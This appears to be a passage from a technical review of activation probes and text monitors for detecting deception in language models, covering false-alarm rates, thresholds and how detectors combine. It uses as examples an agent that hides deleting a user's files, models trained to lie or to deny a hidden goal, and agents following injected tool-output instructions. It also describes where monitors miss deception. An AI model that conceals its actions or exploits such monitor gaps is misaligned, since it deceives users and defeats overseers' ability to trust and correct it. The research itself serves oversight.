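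| An unstored relation | Separate readings of belief, assertion and intent, and a rule that combines them | Cases where any one reading fails | Near misses, which have all the components but one |

If deception is a single direction, the operator needs only one weighted sum per token and one threshold. The direction would also cover concealment without a false statement, as when an agent deletes a customer's files and writes only that the nightly backup ran. Most existing deception probes follow this design. Natarajan and colleagues found that the default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

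For overlapping directions, Natarajan and colleagues recommend that each organisation decide which kinds of deception it fears most and use probes matched to them, since matched probes scored higher in their tests. Running many probes at once produces more false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest exchanges and their errors are independent, about 15% of honest exchanges (1 − 0.99¹⁶) will be flagged by at least one probe. Moustafa and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a gate that sends each exchange to a specialist probe, for example one for safety-related choices and another for role-play. Recognising the situation is easier than recognising deception, but one situation can produce several kinds of deception.

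If the model stores the relation, the monitor has to read the right layer at the right time. Claude 3.5 Haiku activated its features for making a bomb only after it had begun to answer, and a deception probe that reads too early would similarly find only the components. The best layer also varies between datasets. Moustafa and colleagues trained logistic regression probes at two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, one fifth and two thirds of the way through. The deeper probe was better at detecting lies about the model itself (an AUROC of 0.84 versus 0.76) but worse on wrong answers to hazardous questions (0.31 versus 0.64). This suggests that the model doesn't always store the relation in the same place, although many labels in the second dataset are doubtful.

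The best support for a single well-placed probe comes from von Klinski and colleagues. Their probe reads the token that ends the model's turn, and its training data separate truth from compliance. It was the only probe they tested that never scored below 0.900 on role-play answers in any of three models. However, it detects contradictions of the model's default belief, so it flags the model for playing a flat-earther even when the user asked it to. An operator looking for strategic deception would count that as a false alarm. The probe would probably miss the message about the nightly backup, because that message is true.

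Good results on control tests don't guarantee that a probe will work elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for confounders from von Klinski and colleagues, but it scored 0.171 when true and false answers appeared under the same persona prompt.

With an unstored relation, the monitor has to compare the components itself. If the belief reading is wrong in 5% of cases and the assertion reading in another 5%, and these errors are independent, the comparison is wrong whenever exactly one of them is:

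2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%.

That would produce 95,000 apparent lies in a million honest exchanges, before the monitor tests for intent. Taking the assertion from the text would roughly halve the error. The monitor also needs a specific claim to check, and a long reply may contain dozens. A follow-up question such as "Can I restore my files today?" solves this by specifying which claim to check.

### False alarms in a million exchanges

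Deception is probably rare in ordinary use, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than hits. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are deceptive, and that a single probe catches 90% of them and flags 1% of the honest ones:

hits = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000.

Only about one alarm in 112 is real.

Now suppose the operator instead uses three probes, which detect whether the model believes a claim is false, whether it presents the claim to the user as true, and whether it wants the user to believe it. Each probe fires in 95% of the cases where its component is present and 5% of those where it is absent. The monitor raises an alarm only if all three fire. If the probes' errors are independent, the monitor catches about 86 of the 100 deceptive exchanges (0.95³ × 100).

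The number of false alarms depends on which of the three components the honest exchanges contain. Suppose 10% of these exchanges lack exactly one component and the rest lack all three.

| Honest exchanges | Number | Chance of an alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack one component | 99,990 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 4.5% | 4,512 |
| Lack all three | 899,910 | 0.05³ = 0.0125% | 112 |

The three probes raise about 4,600 false alarms in total, less than half as many as the single probe, but they also get about four fewer hits. Nearly all of these false alarms are near misses, honest exchanges that lack only one of the three components. A sincere mistake lacks the first, a lie that the model considers but doesn't tell lacks the second, and a known falsehood in a story lacks the third. If only 1% of honest exchanges were near misses, there would be about 575 false alarms. If more than 22%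 were, the three probes would raise more false alarms than the single one.

The example favors the single probe, because it assumes that near misses trigger it no more often than other exchanges do. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this difference for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not deception. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. If 10% of honest prompts were near misses, these rates would give an overall false-alarm rate of 1.3%, with about half of the false alarms coming from near misses. The researchers deliberately accepted the higher rate on harmless security questions. When they set thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times the weight of those on harmless security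 questions, and 10 times the weight of missed attacks.

### Why the probes' errors are unlikely to be independent

The figure of 112 false alarms depends almost entirely on the three probes' errors being independent. A spy novel can activate representations of false belief, assertion and intent to mislead together, although the model isn't misleading its user. If 1% of the exchanges that lack all three components set off all three probes, they would add about 9,000 false alarms, and the total would exceed the single probe's.

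The way probes are trained can also make their errors overlap. Researchers often train probes on similar prompts and at the same layer, so probes for different properties can learn the same shortcut. Natarajan and colleagues built seven control probes for behaviours that aren't deceptive, such as joking, asking for clarification and protecting privacy. Their scores still correlated with one another at 0.47 to 0.84.

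The monitor misses fewer deceptive exchanges when the probes' misses overlap. It would catch 95 of the 100 if all three probes always failed on the same exchanges, and 85 if no two ever failed on the same one.

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that combines detectors using logical rules. They trained a small neural network on Mistral-7B's activations to recognise 23 elements, such as making a threat or asking for personal information. Their rule for tax scams requires both a threat and the topic of taxation. For comparison, they trained another classifier directly on activations from nine kinds of misuse. The test set contained 500 harmless but closely related conversations for each kind of misuse.

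The direct classifier flagged 7% of these near misses on average, and 35% of those related to phishing. The rules flagged less than 1% on average. The published accuracies imply that both monitors caught a little over 90% of the misuse, so the rules reduced false alarms without missing more misuse.

The rules flagged 0.8% of ordinary conversations in one collection and 8.8% in another, UltraChat. The higher rate would produce 88,000 false alarms in the worked example. One possible cause is that a rule's elements only have to appear somewhere in the conversation, so a long chat can satisfy the rule by accident.

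The elements are activities and topics rather than belief, assertion and intent, so the test is only indirect evidence about deception. One of Rozenfeld and colleagues' smaller tests comes closer, using a model that worked self-promotion into medical advice. Their monitor caught 73% of the cases, while GPT-4 caught 24% by reading the text. But the monitor checked for attempts to build trust combined with the topic of healthcare, and both are also present in honest, reassuring medical advice.

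### Setting a threshold

A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose every deceptive exchange scores above 92% of the honest ones and below the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of honest exchanges catches no deception.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar result in practice. A monitor predicted whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B would carry out malicious instructions it had read in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. By Gao's own standard, 38 cases are slightly too few for a firm conclusion. Monitors that combined activations with the text did better on two other tasks, catching 64% of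 high-stakes requests and 72% of upcoming refusals at the 5% threshold.

Checking each exchange several times adds false alarms, just as running several probes does. Ten independent checks per exchange would raise the single probe's false alarms from 10,000 to about 96,000.

An operator also needs many honest examples to set a strict threshold. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m honest exchanges. To be 95% confident that at most a share α of future honest exchanges will exceed it, the operator needs

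(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05.

This requires 299 exchanges for a rate of 1%, and 29,956 for a rate of one in 10,000. The second rate would produce about 100 false alarms in the worked example, as many as there are deceptive exchanges. The calculation assumes that the examples are independent and resemble the traffic the monitor will read.

Designers of monitors for long texts must also choose how to combine scores across tokens. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of the attack requests that Kramár and colleagues placed in very long prompts full of code. When they took the highest running average instead, the probe missed under 2% but flagged 14% of long ordinary prompts. Their selected probe transforms each activation with a small neural network, then takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of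 the long ordinary prompts. Designers of a deception monitor would face the same choice when one misleading sentence appears in a long report.

Researchers disagree about whether a paper on deception detection must document the intended balance between false alarms and misses. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (FAR.AI staff, 2026) describes a vote among researchers at a February 2026 workshop held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Seven participants considered documenting the balance essential, five considered it optional and two considered it neither. One participant proposed requiring it only for detectors in use.

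### What activations add to the text

Gao points out that a model's activations are a fixed function of the text it has processed. An ideal monitor that had all this text and could reproduce the function would therefore do at least as well as any probe. Real text monitors can't reproduce it, so adding a probe may still help.

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) measured this benefit in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. They compared monitors that had only the text with monitors that also had the output of deception probes. The probes improved detection only slightly. EleutherAI's competition entry also gained little from internal signals.

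Text monitors do especially well when they can read a model's written reasoning. On Cooney and colleagues' models that had learned to lie in training, a language model that read the reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the follow-up probe. This comparison favours the text monitor, because the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

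The evidence for probes is stronger when the target is a harmful request. *Beyond Linear Probes* found in preliminary tests that activation probes did better than three much larger language models, including GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash both missed 8.6% of short attack requests, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the researchers let the probe decide the clear cases and referred the uncertain 8% of prompts to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini to detect misuse.

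In the worked example, a language model could review the roughly 10,000 exchanges that the single probe flags. If it correctly flagged 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, 81 deceptive exchanges and 100 false alarms would remain. But many of the harmless exchanges it reviewed would closely resemble deceptive ones. Flash flagged 14% of harmless security questions, and at that rate about 1,400 false alarms would remain.

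### Targeted probes and general lie detection

Natarajan and colleagues' advice suits an operator who knows what to look for. A bank that worries about a trading agent hiding its trades can collect examples of that behaviour, use its own traffic to set a threshold, and accept that the monitor will miss other deception. But the benefit varies between models. When Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied prompts, balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen3.5-27B.

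*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) argues for general lie detectors that read activations. The team worries most about a model that acquires harmful aims and hides them during safety tests. Developers may not know what such a model would hide, so they can't choose a matching probe in advance. With a reliable general detector, they could find hidden faults, change the training and test again.

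The team argues that a model must represent both the truth and the fact that it is deceiving to keep a deception consistent across many situations. This is a reason to expect some internal signal, but not necessarily a single direction. A model could keep its story consistent by using the truth and its aim as separate inputs, or by using different directions for different deceptions. The team acknowledges that linear probes can find only linear features and may pick out the wrong ones, and that how well they transfer to new situations needs much more study.

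The team also trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny that it had this goal. A language model that questioned it couldn't uncover the goal. But anyone who compared enough of its answers could notice the habit, and the team doesn't report whether a probe could detect it. The demonstration is better evidence that questioning can miss a hidden goal than that probes can find one.

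Cooney and colleagues' results offer some support for general detection. They tested four lie detectors, two of which read activations, on lies induced by prompts in 31 models. All four tended to work better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). After testing models that had learned to lie in training, they concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other auditing tools.

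Follow-up questions could combine the two approaches. FAR.AI's team suggests asking the model whether its answers were what the user would expect if fully informed, filling in "yes" as the reply, and checking whether a detector classifies that "yes" as a lie. For the agent that mentioned only the nightly backup, "yes" would be false. Many kinds of deception would then reduce to one, a false answer about the model's own conduct, and a single probe for such answers might detect them all.

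It is still unclear whether lie detectors work on replies the model didn't write. Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe reads replies the model did write, but it was much less accurate on models that had learned to lie in training than on models prompted to lie.
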